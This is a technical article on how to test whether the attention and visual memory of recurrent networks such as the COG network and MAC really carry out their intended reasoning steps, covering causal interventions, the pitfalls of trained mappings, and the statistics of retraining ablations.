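# Testing whether attention and memory in recurrent visual networks carry out the intended steps

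## What a recurrent visual network does and what is claimed of it

A recurrent visual network is a neural network that processes an image, or a series of images, in several steps. At every step it applies the same weights, the numbers set by training, and passes a hidden state on to the next step. The hidden state is a vector or a small stack of maps, and it must hold whatever the network retains from earlier steps for later use. Psychologists and neuroscientists call this role working memory. Many of these networks also use attention, computing new multipliers at each step that make some parts of the input count more than others in the current computation.

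Designers of recurrent visual networks often claim that their network not only scores well but also solves its task by steps a person could follow, such as finding the red object, attending to the object to its left, and naming that object's colour. If true, this is useful, because someone who knows the steps can predict which new questions the network will get right. But training often rewards only the final answer, so the network may instead learn a shortcut, a different computation that gives right answers on the test data, and its attention may still look sensible.

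Yang, Ganichev and colleagues (2018), in *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory*, made a claim of this kind about a network that follows written instructions as it processes a sequence of images. The group came from New York University's Center for Neural Science and from Google Brain. The design reflects the group's ties to neuroscience, with the network's visual memory inspired by the posterior parietal cortex and its controller by the prefrontal cortex. The network has no name of its own, so "COG network" is a convenient label, after COG, the dataset the group built alongside it.

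### The parts of the network

The COG network consists of an image system, a word system, a visual short-term memory, and a controller that steers the other three.

The image system takes a picture of 112 by 112 pixels and passes it through four convolutional layers. Each layer slides small 3 by 3 filters across its input, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers measuring how strongly one pattern is present at each place. The layers have 32, 64, 64 and 128 maps, and each layer halves the height and width, so the top layer has 128 maps of 7 by 7 cells. Each of the 49 cells corresponds to a patch of roughly 16 by 16 pixels.

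Feature attention favours a property wherever it occurs in the picture. It multiplies every value in a map by one number and adds another, using a separate pair of numbers for each map. This technique is called feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM. Suppose one map responds to red and has the value 0.5 where there is a red object. A scale of 2 and a shift of 0 raise that value to 1. A scale of 1 and a shift of −1 lower it to −0.5, and the next operation, which sets negative values to zero, changes it to 0.

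Spatial attention favours a location regardless of what is there. It consists of 49 positive weights, one for each cell of the grid, which sum to one and apply equally to all 128 maps. Each weight is about 0.02 when attention is spread evenly, but if one cell has a weight of 0.5, the other 48 average about 0.01. Two objects in the same cell get the same weight, so only feature attention can distinguish them.

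Semantic attention acts on the words of the instruction. Before the task begins, the word system turns each word into 64 numbers and runs the sentence in both directions through an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network whose gates regulate what it keeps. This produces a vector of 128 numbers for each word. At each step the controller issues a query vector q, and the system scores every word vector k against it by the sum over i of vᵢ · tanh(qᵢ + kᵢ), where v is a learned vector. It then returns the sum of the word vectors, weighted by their scores. Because the LSTM has run over the whole sentence, the vector for "red" also carries some information about the neighbouring words, so a high weight on "red" does not show that the network retrieved only redness.

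The visual short-term memory, or vSTM, is a small stack of maps on the same 7 by 7 grid; the best network for the COG dataset had four. Two equations govern it:

cₜ = fₜ ∗ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ∗ xₜ

hₜ = oₜ ∗ tanh(cₜ)

Here cₜ is the content of the memory at step t, xₜ is the image activity after attention is applied, and hₜ is the memory's output. The forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old content is kept, the input gate iₜ sets how much of the new image enters, and the output gate oₜ sets how much of the content the other systems receive. The star denotes convolution. In an ordinary convolutional LSTM the memory computes these gates itself, but in the COG network the controller supplies all of them.

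All the convolutions are 1 by 1, so nothing in the memory moves from one cell to another, and each gate acts the same way on all 49 cells. The gates can control when the memory stores something, but not where. For the network to store the position of one object and ignore another, attention has to suppress the other object before the image activity reaches the memory. A claim about this memory is therefore partly a claim about attention.

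The forget gate must stay close to 1 for the network to remember an object across several images. The best network ran five steps on each image, so the trace of an object seen in the first image and needed in the fourth has to last through 15 updates. With a forget gate of 0.9, about 21% of the trace remains after 15 updates, and with 0.99, about 86% remains.

The controller is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM that computes at each step how much of its old state to keep. It receives the attended image, the retrieved words and the output of the vSTM, and produces the network's one-word answers. Its hidden state also persists from step to step. The COG network could therefore keep a fact about an earlier image in either the controller or the vSTM, but only the vSTM is laid out so that a person can view it as a picture.

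### One pondering step

The network makes several internal updates while the image stays the same. Each is a pondering step, and it runs roughly in this order:

1. The controller's hidden state yields a query, and semantic attention returns a weighted mix of the instruction's words.
2. This mix yields the scales and shifts of feature attention, which act on the upper part of the image system.
3. The controller's hidden state yields the 49 weights of spatial attention, which multiply the top layer.
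4. The hidden state and the retrieved words together yield the three gates, and the vSTM updates its maps.
5. The controller takes in the attended image, the retrieved words and the vSTM output, and updates its hidden state.
6. The controller yields a word, and the vSTM yields a point on the grid, as candidate answers.

The network's wiring lets the controller influence feature attention only through the words of the instruction, so to favour red, the controller must retrieve something from them that stands for red. Spatial attention has no such restriction because its weights come directly from the hidden state.

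For each image, training compares only the output of the last pondering step with the correct answer. It doesn't specify what the network should attend to or hold in memory at any step. Any orderly procedure the network follows is therefore one that training happened to find, which makes the designers' claim interesting and means it has to be tested.

### The two tasks

Yang and colleagues trained the design on two datasets. One of them, CLEVR, asks questions about single computer-generated images of objects that differ in shape, colour, size and material. Johnson, Li and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *CLEVR* as a diagnostic test for visual reasoning. *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022) puts its size at 100,000 images and 864,968 questions. Each question comes with a functional program that lists the operations needed to answer it. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025)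 gives the example of filtering for red, relating to the left, and counting, which in English would be something like "How many things are left of the red one?" These programs are useful for comparing a network's steps with the intended ones, because they already specify the intended steps for each question. But a CLEVR image stays in view throughout, so the task doesn't require memory of earlier images.

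COG adds time by presenting a sequence of simple images. Each example also includes an instruction and a correct response for every image, either a word or a place to point to. Each object has one of 19 colours and one of 32 shapes, which are six geometric figures and the 26 letters. (Yang and colleagues list 33 shapes, but their total of 608 combinations of colour and shape fits 32.) In the standard setting there are four images, the network may have to remember an object for up to three images, and each image contains at most one distractor.

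Eight operators generate all the instructions. Select picks out objects by colour, shape, position or time; GetColor, GetShape and GetLoc read off an attribute; Exist checks whether a set contains anything; Equal compares two attributes; And joins two conditions; Switch chooses between two branches. Each of the 44 tasks chains together 2 to 11 of these operators, and filling in the colours, shapes and times gives more than two trillion instances. For example, the network may have to judge whether the latest "b" has the same colour as the last circle. "Latest" includes the current image but "last" excludes it, so the circle is always from an earlier image and the network must have stored its colour.

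If some answers were more common than others, a network could score well by guessing. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues' program first picks the answer and then builds images that lead to it. When the answer to "is there a red circle?" should be no, the program adds a near miss, such as a red square or a green circle, so that counting objects does not help. Balanced answers still allow shortcuts, for example with the And operator. To make And false, the program makes only the first condition true with probability 0.41, only the second true with probability 0.41, and both false with probability 0.17, which keeps the two conditions statistically independent. If And is true half the time, each condition is true about 71% of the time, and a network that evaluated only one condition would still answer correctly in about 79% of cases.

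On CLEVR the best network reached 96.8%, against 92.6% for people and 98.9% for the strongest competitor that Yang and colleagues listed. On COG the best network reached 93.7% in the standard setting. These 2018 scores are now only of historical interest, but two details affect what one can say about the network's procedure. The CLEVR network used 12 pondering steps and had its visual memory (vSTM) switched off, since CLEVR requires no pointing, so its score is not evidence about that memory. On COG, 93.7% was the highest score among 50 networks with identical settings, which averaged 90.6% with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Networks that differ that much in score may well also differ in procedure, so a description of what one of them does need not hold for the rest.

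Yang and colleagues also trained groups of networks on 43 of the 44 tasks and tested them on the one left out. The best network for each missing task averaged 85.4%, far above the chance level of 26.7% but below the 95.7% on tasks included in training. This result would be expected if the networks had learned reusable steps, but also if the missing task resembled other tasks closely enough for shortcuts learned on those to carry over. Some of the tasks are closely similar, since all 44 are built from only eight operators.

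### The claim, and three ways to read it

In their introduction, Yang and colleagues write that "the network employs human-interpretable, attention mechanisms" to solve the tasks, citing ablation studies and an analysis of the network's dynamics. They are more careful elsewhere. In the abstract they attribute the finding to "preliminary analyses", and in the conclusion they call attention signals "clues" to how the model breaks an instruction down. Some of this difference is normal between a paper's headline claim and its discussion. But the claim in the introduction can also mean quite different things, and evidence for one meaning may be no evidence for another.

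Suppose the intended procedure for the question about the "b" and the circle includes the step "keep the circle in visual memory until the b appears".

The weakest claim is that the component is useful, meaning that a network with a vSTM learns the task better than one without. Yang and colleagues tested this for each main component by removing it from the design, training the reduced network from scratch, and comparing its scores with those of the full network. The result can be sound even if the vSTM does something other than the intended step. It might hold the positions of distractors, or it might just make the network easier to train.

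A stronger reading is that the component's activity looks like the step. For example, after the circle has left the screen, one of the memory maps still shows a bright spot where it stood. Yang and colleagues offer this kind of evidence in pictures of attention and memory for individual examples, and in a statistical description of the controller's activity. The pictures are more impressive because training set no target for the intermediate steps. Even so, the bright spot could have no effect on the answer. The question is about the circle's colour, and the controller, which produces the one-word answer, may have stored that colour in its own hidden state as soon as the circle appeared.

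The strongest interpretation is that the activity causes the step, so the network answers as it does because its memory holds the circle. If so, changing that memory in the trained network, for example by replacing the trace of a red circle with that of a green one, should change the answer as the procedure predicts. No analysis in the 2018 paper changes the memory in this way and then checks the answer.

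The words "employs" and "to solve" suggest the causal reading, while the evidence supports usefulness and, for the examples shown, resemblance. The claim may still be true, because everything Yang and colleagues report is compatible with a network that carries out the steps just as a person would describe them, but the same results are also compatible with networks that work differently.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that the same gap is common in work on large language models. They sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. The lowest rung is associations (does this activity go together with that behaviour?), the middle is interventions (does changing the activity change the behaviour?), and the top is counterfactuals (for this very input, would a change have altered the outcome?). Evidence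 from one rung does not justify a claim on the next one up. In a typical failure they describe, a probe (a small classifier trained to read some variable from a network's activity) is highly accurate, but pushing the activity in the direction it found has no reliable effect on behaviour.

The ladder fits the COG case, with one complication. Resemblance is an association, and the causal reading requires an intervention. Removing a component and retraining is also an intervention, but it changes the design and produces a second network with its own solution. This shows what training can achieve without the component, not what the component does in the original network.

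### Why the question matters again in 2026

Recurrent networks were out of favor for several years after transformers, which process all positions of a sequence in parallel, replaced them as the usual basis of language models and of vision-language models, which take images as well as text. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), recurrent networks were held back because they process their input strictly one item at a time and rely on a single evolving hidden state to carry information over long stretches.

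Recurrence has since returned inside the transformer. In what *LoopZip* (2026) calls a looped vision-language model, the language part runs the same block of layers several times, each time on the state left by the previous pass. These passes are in effect pondering steps. *Loop to Look Better* (2026) puts the loop inside the image encoder instead. Other models loop over time, as the COG network does from one image to the next. For example, *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave a pretrained model a recurrent state so that it could follow a ball hidden under cups that change places.

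*LoopVL* (Qian, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports "Visual Aha Moments", marked shifts in where the model's attention falls as it enters its second cycle over the same image. The idea has an appeal similar to that of the 2018 paper, but the claims are more cautious. Qian and colleagues treat attention as a measure of how the model weights parts of the image, not as an explanation of its answers, and they leave stronger causal claims to controlled tests.

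The issue is clearest in small recurrent puzzle solvers, which do little besides repeated refinement. The *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), with 27 million parameters, works on hard Sudokus, mazes and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. It has a fast and a slow module, which may suggest that one plans while the other works out details. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) called the model "not yet well understood" and reported better generalisation from a single network of 7 million parameters, which at least casts doubt on whether the two levels are necessary. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) has since examined the inside of the trained model, using interventions on Sudoku and mazes. For ARC-AGI, it only reads the model's representations, because the puzzles differ so much that the effects of an intervention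 are hard to interpret.

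## Writing down the intended steps so that the network can fail them

The statement "the network reasons step by step" rules out very little, because every recurrent network takes steps and any network that answers questions about earlier images must retain something from them. To make the claim falsifiable, a tester has to specify a value, say when and where the network should hold it, and predict how the answer would change if the value changed.

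### Choosing the task and balancing the answers

This is easiest with tasks that a program has built from a graph of operators, because the graph lists the values a correct procedure could compute. Take the question "Is the colour of the last circle the same as that of the current square?" In COG's terms it needs five operations:

1. Select the last circle.
2. GetColor of that circle.
3. Select the current square.
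4. GetColor of that square.
5. Equal, applied to the two colours.

The list specifies which values depend on which, but not how many pondering steps each operation should take. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their operators are simple only in an intuitive sense. Select is trivial for a program that has every object's colour and shape stored, but the network has to work from pixels.

A network that can guess the answers well doesn't need to carry out the intended steps, so the answers must be balanced. On CLEVR, a baseline that uses only the type of question gets 41.8% right overall and about 51% on questions that compare two attributes. CLEVR uses rejection sampling, which generates examples at random and discards those that upset the balance. COG's program instead picks the answers first, then works backwards from them through both the operators and the images.

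Suppose the program has randomly chosen "yes" as the answer for the fourth image. It starts at Equal and picks the same colour twice, say blue. GetColor turns each colour into a request for one blue object. For the square, the program checks whether the fourth image already has a blue one and adds one if not. For the circle, it searches the earlier images, and if it finds nothing suitable, it places a blue circle a random number of images back. Then it moves on to the third image. Working backwards lets it add objects to early images that later answers depend on. Of the 44 tasks, 39 use this method. The other five imitate laboratory experiments and have hand-designed image sequences, so a tester should check their balance separately.

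COG's near misses, which differ from the requested object in a single attribute, guard against a different kind of guessing. A network might answer "is there a red circle?" by checking only for red. If the object added in the "no" cases were random, it would be red about 5% of the time, so this network would get about 5% of the "no" cases wrong and score about 97% overall. If the added object is instead a near miss, and red non-circles are as common as non-red circles, the network gets half of the "no" cases wrong and scores 75%.

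The circle-and-square question lacks this protection. Both of its Selects have to find something, so the program never adds a near miss, and only randomly placed distractors can make a shortcut fail. Suppose a network answers "yes" whenever the square's colour has appeared before on any object. If three other objects came earlier, with colours drawn evenly from the 19, this shortcut fails on about 15% of the "no" cases and scores about 92%. The best COG network scored 93.7% over all tasks, so accuracy on ordinary data would hardly expose the shortcut, and the tester has to build sequences that make it fail.

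### The example, image by image

The following four images are enough to separate the intended procedure from three shortcuts.

| Image | Objects shown | Circle colour held from earlier images | Where attention should go | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red circle | none | circle | none yet |
| 2 | blue circle | red | circle | none yet |
| 3 | red square | blue | square | no |
| 4 | blue square, green circle | blue | square, then circle | yes |

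On the second image, the network has to replace the stored red with blue. "Last" excludes the current image, so on the fourth image the network must either compare the square with the stored blue before storing the green circle for any later question, or keep the two colours separate.

| Procedure | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the square with the last circle (intended) | no | yes |
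| Check whether any earlier object had the square's colour | yes | yes |
| Compare the square with the latest circle, current image included | no | no |
| Compare the square with the first circle | yes | no |

Each procedure gives a different pair of answers. If a network gets both images right over many sequences of this form with the colours changed, it is not using any of these three shortcuts. It could still be using a shortcut nobody has thought of, which is a reason to test the inside of the network as well.

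The memory column lists "colour", so the test has to check whether the memory holds colour specifically. In the one COG example for which Yang and colleagues show activity, the visual short-term memory (vSTM) stores the locations of objects even when the network doesn't immediately need them for pointing. A bright spot where the circle stood would therefore be weak evidence that the memory holds blue.

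### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to test such a list of steps against a network's internal activity. The tester writes the steps as a high-level model, a small program with named variables, and maps each variable to a part of the network. The tester then replaces that part's activity in one run with its activity from another (patching) and checks whether the output changes as the high-level model predicts.

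Their example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, holds the sum at some location, and then adds z. To test this, researchers can run the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), then copy the activity at that location from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the first run should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A network that holds something else there, such as x alone, would give a different number.

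For the circle and the square, the high-level model has two variables, C for the colour of the last circle and S for the colour of the current square, and outputs "yes" when they match. One possible mapping assigns C to the four vSTM maps, 196 numbers in all, just before the fourth image. In the sequence above, C and S are both blue, so the output is "yes". Replacing the vSTM maps with those from a run whose last circle was yellow should change the network's output to "no".

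Swapping the entire hidden state would not test the network's procedure. If the controller and the vSTM both come from the yellow run, and the instruction and the fourth image are the same, the network is continuing the yellow run and will answer "no" if it would have done so anyway, whatever its procedure. A network that answers correctly therefore can't fail a test of whether the colour is "somewhere in the hidden state", but it can fail a test of the more specific claim that the colour is in the vSTM.

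Real networks rarely match a high-level model on every pair of runs, so the tester needs a measure of partial success. Geiger and colleagues looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap produced the output that the high-level model predicted. They used 1,000 examples, which give a million ordered pairs, from a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. For almost every step they tested, the set was much larger for a network built on the language model BERT, which scored 88.5% on the task, than for an LSTM that scored 46.3%. Later work mostly reports interchange accuracy, the share of pairs in which the network's output after the swap matches the high-level model's prediction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses it to measure how closely a high-level model approximates a network.

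### Why the baseline matters

Interchange accuracy can look high even when the swap has little effect. Suppose a test has 200 pairs, and the swap should change the answer in 100 of them and leave it unchanged in the rest. A network that gets all 100 unchanged pairs and 70 of the changed ones right scores 85%. But a swap that does nothing scores 50%, because it gets every unchanged pair right. The informative figure is accuracy on the pairs that should change, which is 70% for the network and 0% for a swap that does nothing. Geiger and colleagues guarded against this problem by requiring each set of examples they counted to include at least one pair in which the swap should change the output.

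For yes/no questions, even the changed pairs can give misleading scores. If the tester draws runs at random, the colour swapped in matches the square in only 1 pair out of 19, so the predicted answer is "no" about 95% of the time. If the swap just destroys the memory and the network, finding no match, always answers "no", it would score about 95% overall. It would also score about 95% on the changed pairs, because almost all of them go from "yes" to "no".

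The remedy is to choose 50 pairs for each of the four cases, in which the answer should go from "yes" to "no", go from "no" to "yes", stay at "yes" or stay at "no". The network that always answers "no" then gets 50 of the 100 changed pairs right, all of them "yes" to "no". Accuracy on the "no" to "yes" pairs is worth reporting separately, because they are the hardest to pass by accident. The copied activity has to carry the one colour that matches the square.

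### Mappings that fit any network

So far the mapping has assigned each variable to a part of the network chosen by hand. But a network may spread the circle's colour over many units that also hold other information, and swapping whole units would then fail to isolate it. Researchers therefore often train the mapping. They train a reversible transformation of the hidden state to gather the variable into a few coordinates, swap those coordinates, and transform back. Because the transformation is trained to make the swaps come out as the high-level model predicts, the swaps may succeed even if the network doesn't carry out the intended steps.

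In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that one can map essentially any network to any algorithm if the transformation can be any reversible function. Their assumptions are fairly mild, mainly that the hidden state keeps all information about the input, that every possible output has some hidden state that can produce it, and that the network solves the task. The last assumption mattered little in their experiments. With flexible mappings, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy on a task that involved completing sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned. A small random network exceeded 80% on a task about whether pairs of inputs were equal.

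A random network has learned no steps, so the mapping must be responsible for the result. If the input can still be recovered from the hidden state, a flexible mapping can compute the variable itself and put it wherever a swap will have the right effect. Sutter and colleagues also found a partial check, because the mapping failed when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in training. For COG, a similar check would be to train any mapping on some of the 19 colours and test it on the rest.

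The usual safeguard was to restrict the mapping to linear functions, and in the 2025 experiments linear mappings followed the language model's real ability more closely. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that linearity isn't enough. A linear mapping can combine two directions in the hidden state that are unrelated in normal operation, one that varies with the variable and another that affects the output. Swapping values along the combined direction then changes the output as if the network used the variable.

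Their most worrying case is addition in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The hypothesis, which is plausible and had appeared in an earlier benchmark, was that the model keeps a "carry the one" variable. Turning the carry off in 27 + 64 should give 81 instead of 91. A slightly extended rotation of the hidden state made such swaps work. But when Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions that the mapping had found, the model still added correctly 98.8% of the time, against 99.1% before. This is strong evidence that the model wasn't using those dimensions, though not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a deletion. The 2026 paper concludes that high interchange accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for claiming that the network uses the variable.

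For a network as small as COG's, the simplest protection is to swap the whole vSTM or the controller's whole state between runs that differ only in the circle's colour, which requires no trained mapping. If that fails and a trained mapping seems necessary, varying the square's colour helps, because a mapping that merely links "the circle was red" to "push towards yes" will work for red squares but fail for blue ones.

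### What to fix beforehand

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found responses to social scenes in a dead fish. It collects cases in which interpretability methods, causal ones included, gave plausible explanations of random networks, and it notes that psychology responded to its own false positives with reforms such as registering analyses in advance. With several memory locations, pondering steps and measures to choose from, a tester who decides afterwards will usually find a combination that looks good. For the circle-and-square test, the decisions to write down first are these:

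- The metric should match the claim. Here it is the share of changed pairs that come out as predicted, in each direction separately, at a named location and time, using only runs that the network answered correctly before the swap. With 100 pairs, a result of 70 has a 95% margin of roughly 60 to 78.
- The chance level should come from the swaps that could pass by accident, which are the empty one (0 of 100 changed pairs) and the one that always produces "no" (50 of 100). If the mapping is trained, the tester should also run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights.
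- The number of seeds limits how general the claim can be. If all 5 of 5 training runs pass, one can say with 95% confidence only that more than about 55% of such runs would. With 10 of 10 the figure is about 74%.
- The held-out conditions should be ones where shortcuts give wrong answers, such as a square that matches an earlier triangle but not the last circle. A new task is not automatically such a condition. COG counts "the current red object" and "the latest red object" as two instances of one task, so leaving out a task doesn't test whether the network tells these time words apart.
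- The refuting result needs a number. For the claim that the vSTM holds the circle's colour between images, it might be fewer than 60 of the 100 changed pairs in most of the trained networks.

The threshold of 60 is a judgement, and another tester might choose 80. If the vSTM falls short of the threshold, the colour may still be in the controller, or in both the controller and the vSTM, but testing these new claims would require new pairs of runs.

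## Removing a component and training the network again

The usual evidence that a component matters is a retraining ablation, which compares the full network with one trained from scratch without that component. The result holds only for the amounts of data, parameters and tuning used, and the reduced network may solve the task in a different way.

Retraining a COG network without its visual short-term memory (vSTM) would not show where the full network holds the circle's colour for the question about the last circle and the current square. If the retrained network scores just as well, the full network may still keep the colour in the vSTM. If the score falls by ten points, the vSTM may have held the colour, or it may only have given the error signal a more direct path back to earlier images during training.

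Removing components one at a time can also hide a role that two of them share. If an image contains only one red object, feature attention can pick it out by its colour and spatial attention by its location. Performance might therefore drop sharply only when both are removed. A tester has to remove components in pairs to find such cases, which means testing ten pairs for a network with five components.

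A retraining ablation is good at refuting the claim that a component is necessary. If the reduced network scores as well as the full one, including on sequences where the known shortcuts fail, the task doesn't require the component. Jolicoeur-Martineau used a smaller network to argue in this way that the two levels of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model are unnecessary.

### What takes the component's place

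When a tester removes a component, the result depends on what replaces it. To remove COG's spatial attention, the tester can fix all 49 weights at the same value. The vSTM is harder to remove because it also produces the pointing response. The tester has to add another route from the image to that output, and the score then partly depends on how good the new route is.

MAC, the network that scored 98.9% on CLEVR, shows how much the replacement matters. Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, built it from a cell that runs 12 times and carries two separate states, control and memory, of 512 numbers each. The cell has three units:

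- The control unit scores the words of the question and averages them according to those scores. The result is the instruction for the current step, such as "the sphere in front".
- The read unit compares each of 196 image regions with the previous memory and with the instruction, and returns a weighted average of the regions.
- The write unit combines what the read unit retrieved with the old memory to form the new one.

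Hudson and Manning removed the attention over words in two ways. In one variant, they replaced the control state with a single vector for the whole question, and accuracy fell by 18.5 points (18.2 by the rounded figures in their table). In the other, the control state still changed from step to step but no longer had to be an average of question words. Accuracy fell by only 3.6 points, to 95.3%, although training took about six times as long to converge. The second variant removes only the attention mechanism, whereas the first also removes the step-by-step selection from the question, so the 3.6-point drop is the better estimate of what attention over words adds to final accuracy.

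The reduced network should also be similar to the full network in size and amount of computation. Removing attention rarely changes the size much. COG's spatial attention is a two-layer network with ten hidden units, so with a controller of 512 units it would have fewer than 6,000 parameters, whereas the four convolutional layers have about 130,000. Reducing the number of pondering steps from five to one leaves the number of parameters unchanged, because every step uses the same weights, but the network then runs its loop only once. If it scores worse, the cause may be the smaller total amount of computation rather than the loss of a sequence of steps. A fairer comparison would include a one-step network with a controller large enough to match the five-step network's computation.

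### One design, two datasets

Yang and colleagues removed one component of the COG network at a time. For each reduced network, they tuned the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the layer sizes) again, allowed at most 110% of the original number of parameters, and reported the highest accuracy it reached. They also trained a baseline with all the tested components removed, leaving only the convolutional layers, the LSTM for the words and the GRU controller. This baseline did poorly on both CLEVR and COG.

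The results for single components surprised the researchers. The network depended strongly on feature attention for CLEVR and on spatial attention for COG. Multiple pondering steps were important for both. Semantic attention had little effect on overall accuracy but was more useful for tasks with longer instructions and more operators.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the number of possible objects explains the difference. CLEVR has 3 shapes, 8 colours, 2 sizes and 2 materials, which makes 96 combinations, while COG has 608. The network has roughly 100 feature maps to scale up or down, so it could nearly devote one to each CLEVR object, but not to each COG object.

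This is plausible but not the only explanation. A network could represent colour and shape separately instead of using a map for each combination, and COG has only 51 colours and shapes in total. Some COG tasks also end in pointing, and attention controls which places enter the vSTM. The best networks for the two datasets also differed in their number of pondering steps, in whether they had a vSTM, and in how many layers feature attention acted on (two for CLEVR, one for COG). One could test the explanation by cutting COG down to 8 colours and 12 shapes, to match CLEVR's 96 combinations, and repeating the ablations with all other settings fixed. If Yang and colleagues are right, the network's dependence should shift towards feature attention.

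Whatever the cause, the result is evidence against a single account of how this design reasons. A designer might describe the intended procedure as "select the objects with the right property, then look at the right place". The ablations suggest that the first step matters more on CLEVR and the second matters more on COG, so any claim about the procedure has to name the dataset.

A conclusion about whether a component is needed may also have to specify the type of task, as the result for semantic attention shows. An average loss of 2 points over COG's 44 tasks could be a loss of 2 points on each task, or a loss of 22 points on four tasks and none on the other 40. In the second case, the component is close to essential for a few tasks and irrelevant to the rest. Yang and colleagues therefore broke down their COG results by output type, number of operators, last operator and whether the task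 involves spatial reasoning.

### How many runs to compare

The 50 COG networks with identical settings differed in accuracy by chance alone, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Yang and colleagues tried to reduce this variation with different training schedules, initial weights and optimisers, but each attempt either failed or lowered accuracy. An ablation on COG therefore has to show a larger difference than chance variation between seeds would produce.

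For two designs with n runs each and the same standard deviation s, the standard error of the difference between their means is s · √(2/n), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. With s = 2.8 and five runs each, the standard error is 2.8 × √0.4 ≈ 1.77, and the margin is about 3.5 points. The last column below shows how far the best run would exceed the average if the scores were normally distributed.

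| Runs per design | 95% margin for the difference between two means | Expected lead of the best run over the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 points | 0 |
| 5 | 3.5 points | 3.3 points |
| 10 | 2.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 20 | 1.7 points | 5.2 points |
| 50 | 1.1 points | 6.3 points |

With five runs each, a loss of 3 points could easily be chance, while with 20 runs each it would be fairly clear. These margins assume that the standard deviation is known from the 50 networks. A tester who estimates it from the ten runs being compared needs a margin of about 4.1 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points requires about 31 runs of each design. Training that many networks was slow in 2018, when a COG network took about 34 hours on one graphics processor. Training 20 full networks and 20 of each of five reduced designs would have taken 4,080 hours, or 170 days, on a single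 processor.

Comparing the best runs, as Yang and colleagues did, favors whichever design gets more runs. In the normal case, the best of 50 runs exceeds the best of 5 by about 3 points on average, even if the two designs are equally good. Tuning has the same effect, because each new setting is another chance at a high score. Designers tend to tune the full network for months before the first ablation, so the bias usually favors the full network.

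COG's scores don't follow a normal distribution, though. The best of the 50 networks reached 93.7%, only 3.1 points above the average instead of the expected 6.3. The scores must bunch near the top, with some much weaker runs below. Extra runs therefore give a smaller advantage than the table shows, but the maximum also ignores the weaker runs. Suppose nine of ten full networks reach 93% and one gets stuck at 85%, while only three of ten reduced networks reach 93% and seven get stuck at 85%. Both designs have a maximum of 93%, but their averages are 92.2% and 87.4%. Comparing the maxima would miss that the component makes training more reliable.

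The maximum across runs shows whether a design can learn the task at all, and the average shows how well it usually learns it. A tester can report both, along with the number of runs, and should decide in advance how to handle failed runs. With sequences of eight images and six pondering steps, 10 to 15% of Yang and colleagues' training runs became unstable. Leaving such runs out would favour whichever design fails more often.

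### How much training data

Hudson and Manning trained their MAC variants on all of CLEVR's 700,000 training questions and again on a random tenth of them. The table shows accuracy on the validation set.

| Variant | All data | A tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard MAC | 98.9% | 84.5% |
| Whole question as control | 80.7% | 65.0% |
| Control state not tied to words | 95.3% | 63.2% |
| Control and memory merged | 93.9% | 64.7% |
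| Separate weights for each step | 97.8% | 67.5% |
| State of 256 numbers instead of 512 | 98.4% | 76.3% |
| Memory gate, starting bias 0 | 98.7% | 84.9% |
| Memory gate, starting bias 1 | 99.4% | 68.5% |

The design's central idea is to separate control from memory. When trained on all the data, a network with a single merged state still reached 93.75% accuracy (93.9% in the table), so the separation is useful but far from necessary. With a tenth of the data, merging the states lowered accuracy by 20.2 points (19.8 in the table), which Hudson and Manning took as a strong case for separating them.

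Other results in the same column weaken the case. Halving the size of the states lowered accuracy by 8 points on a tenth of the data, but by only half a point on the full set. The optional memory gate controls how much of the old memory to keep at each step, and its starting bias is a single constant set before training. Changing that constant from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy by 16 points on the small set but raised it slightly on the full one. With little data, then, many changes greatly reduce accuracy, including some unrelated to the intended procedure. Unless researchers tune each variant separately for each amount of data, part of a 20-point loss may come from settings that suited only the full design.

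If removing a component lowers accuracy less as the training data grows, this suggests that the component helps the network learn from fewer examples what it could learn without the component from more. A network with separate weights for each of the 12 steps has far more freedom than one with shared weights. It did nearly as well when trained on all the data, but 17 points worse when trained on a tenth of it. Repeating one operation is evidently a good starting assumption for CLEVR, but the result doesn't show whether that operation is the one the designers intended.

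### Components outside the story

Ablation studies sometimes find that the most important component is one left out of descriptions of how the network reasons. In *GAMR*, Vaishnav and Serre (2022) trained a network inspired by theories of active vision, which hold that the brain solves visual problems through a series of attention shifts that select information and send it to memory. At each of four steps, the network's controller, an LSTM, produces a query that determines how the image features are weighted. The network then stores the weighted features in a memory bank as one vector. After the last step, a small network compares the stored vectors in pairs. The attention weights in the paper's equations apply to feature channels and are the same at every location, as in COG's feature attention, although Vaishnav and Serre describe the attention as moving between locations.

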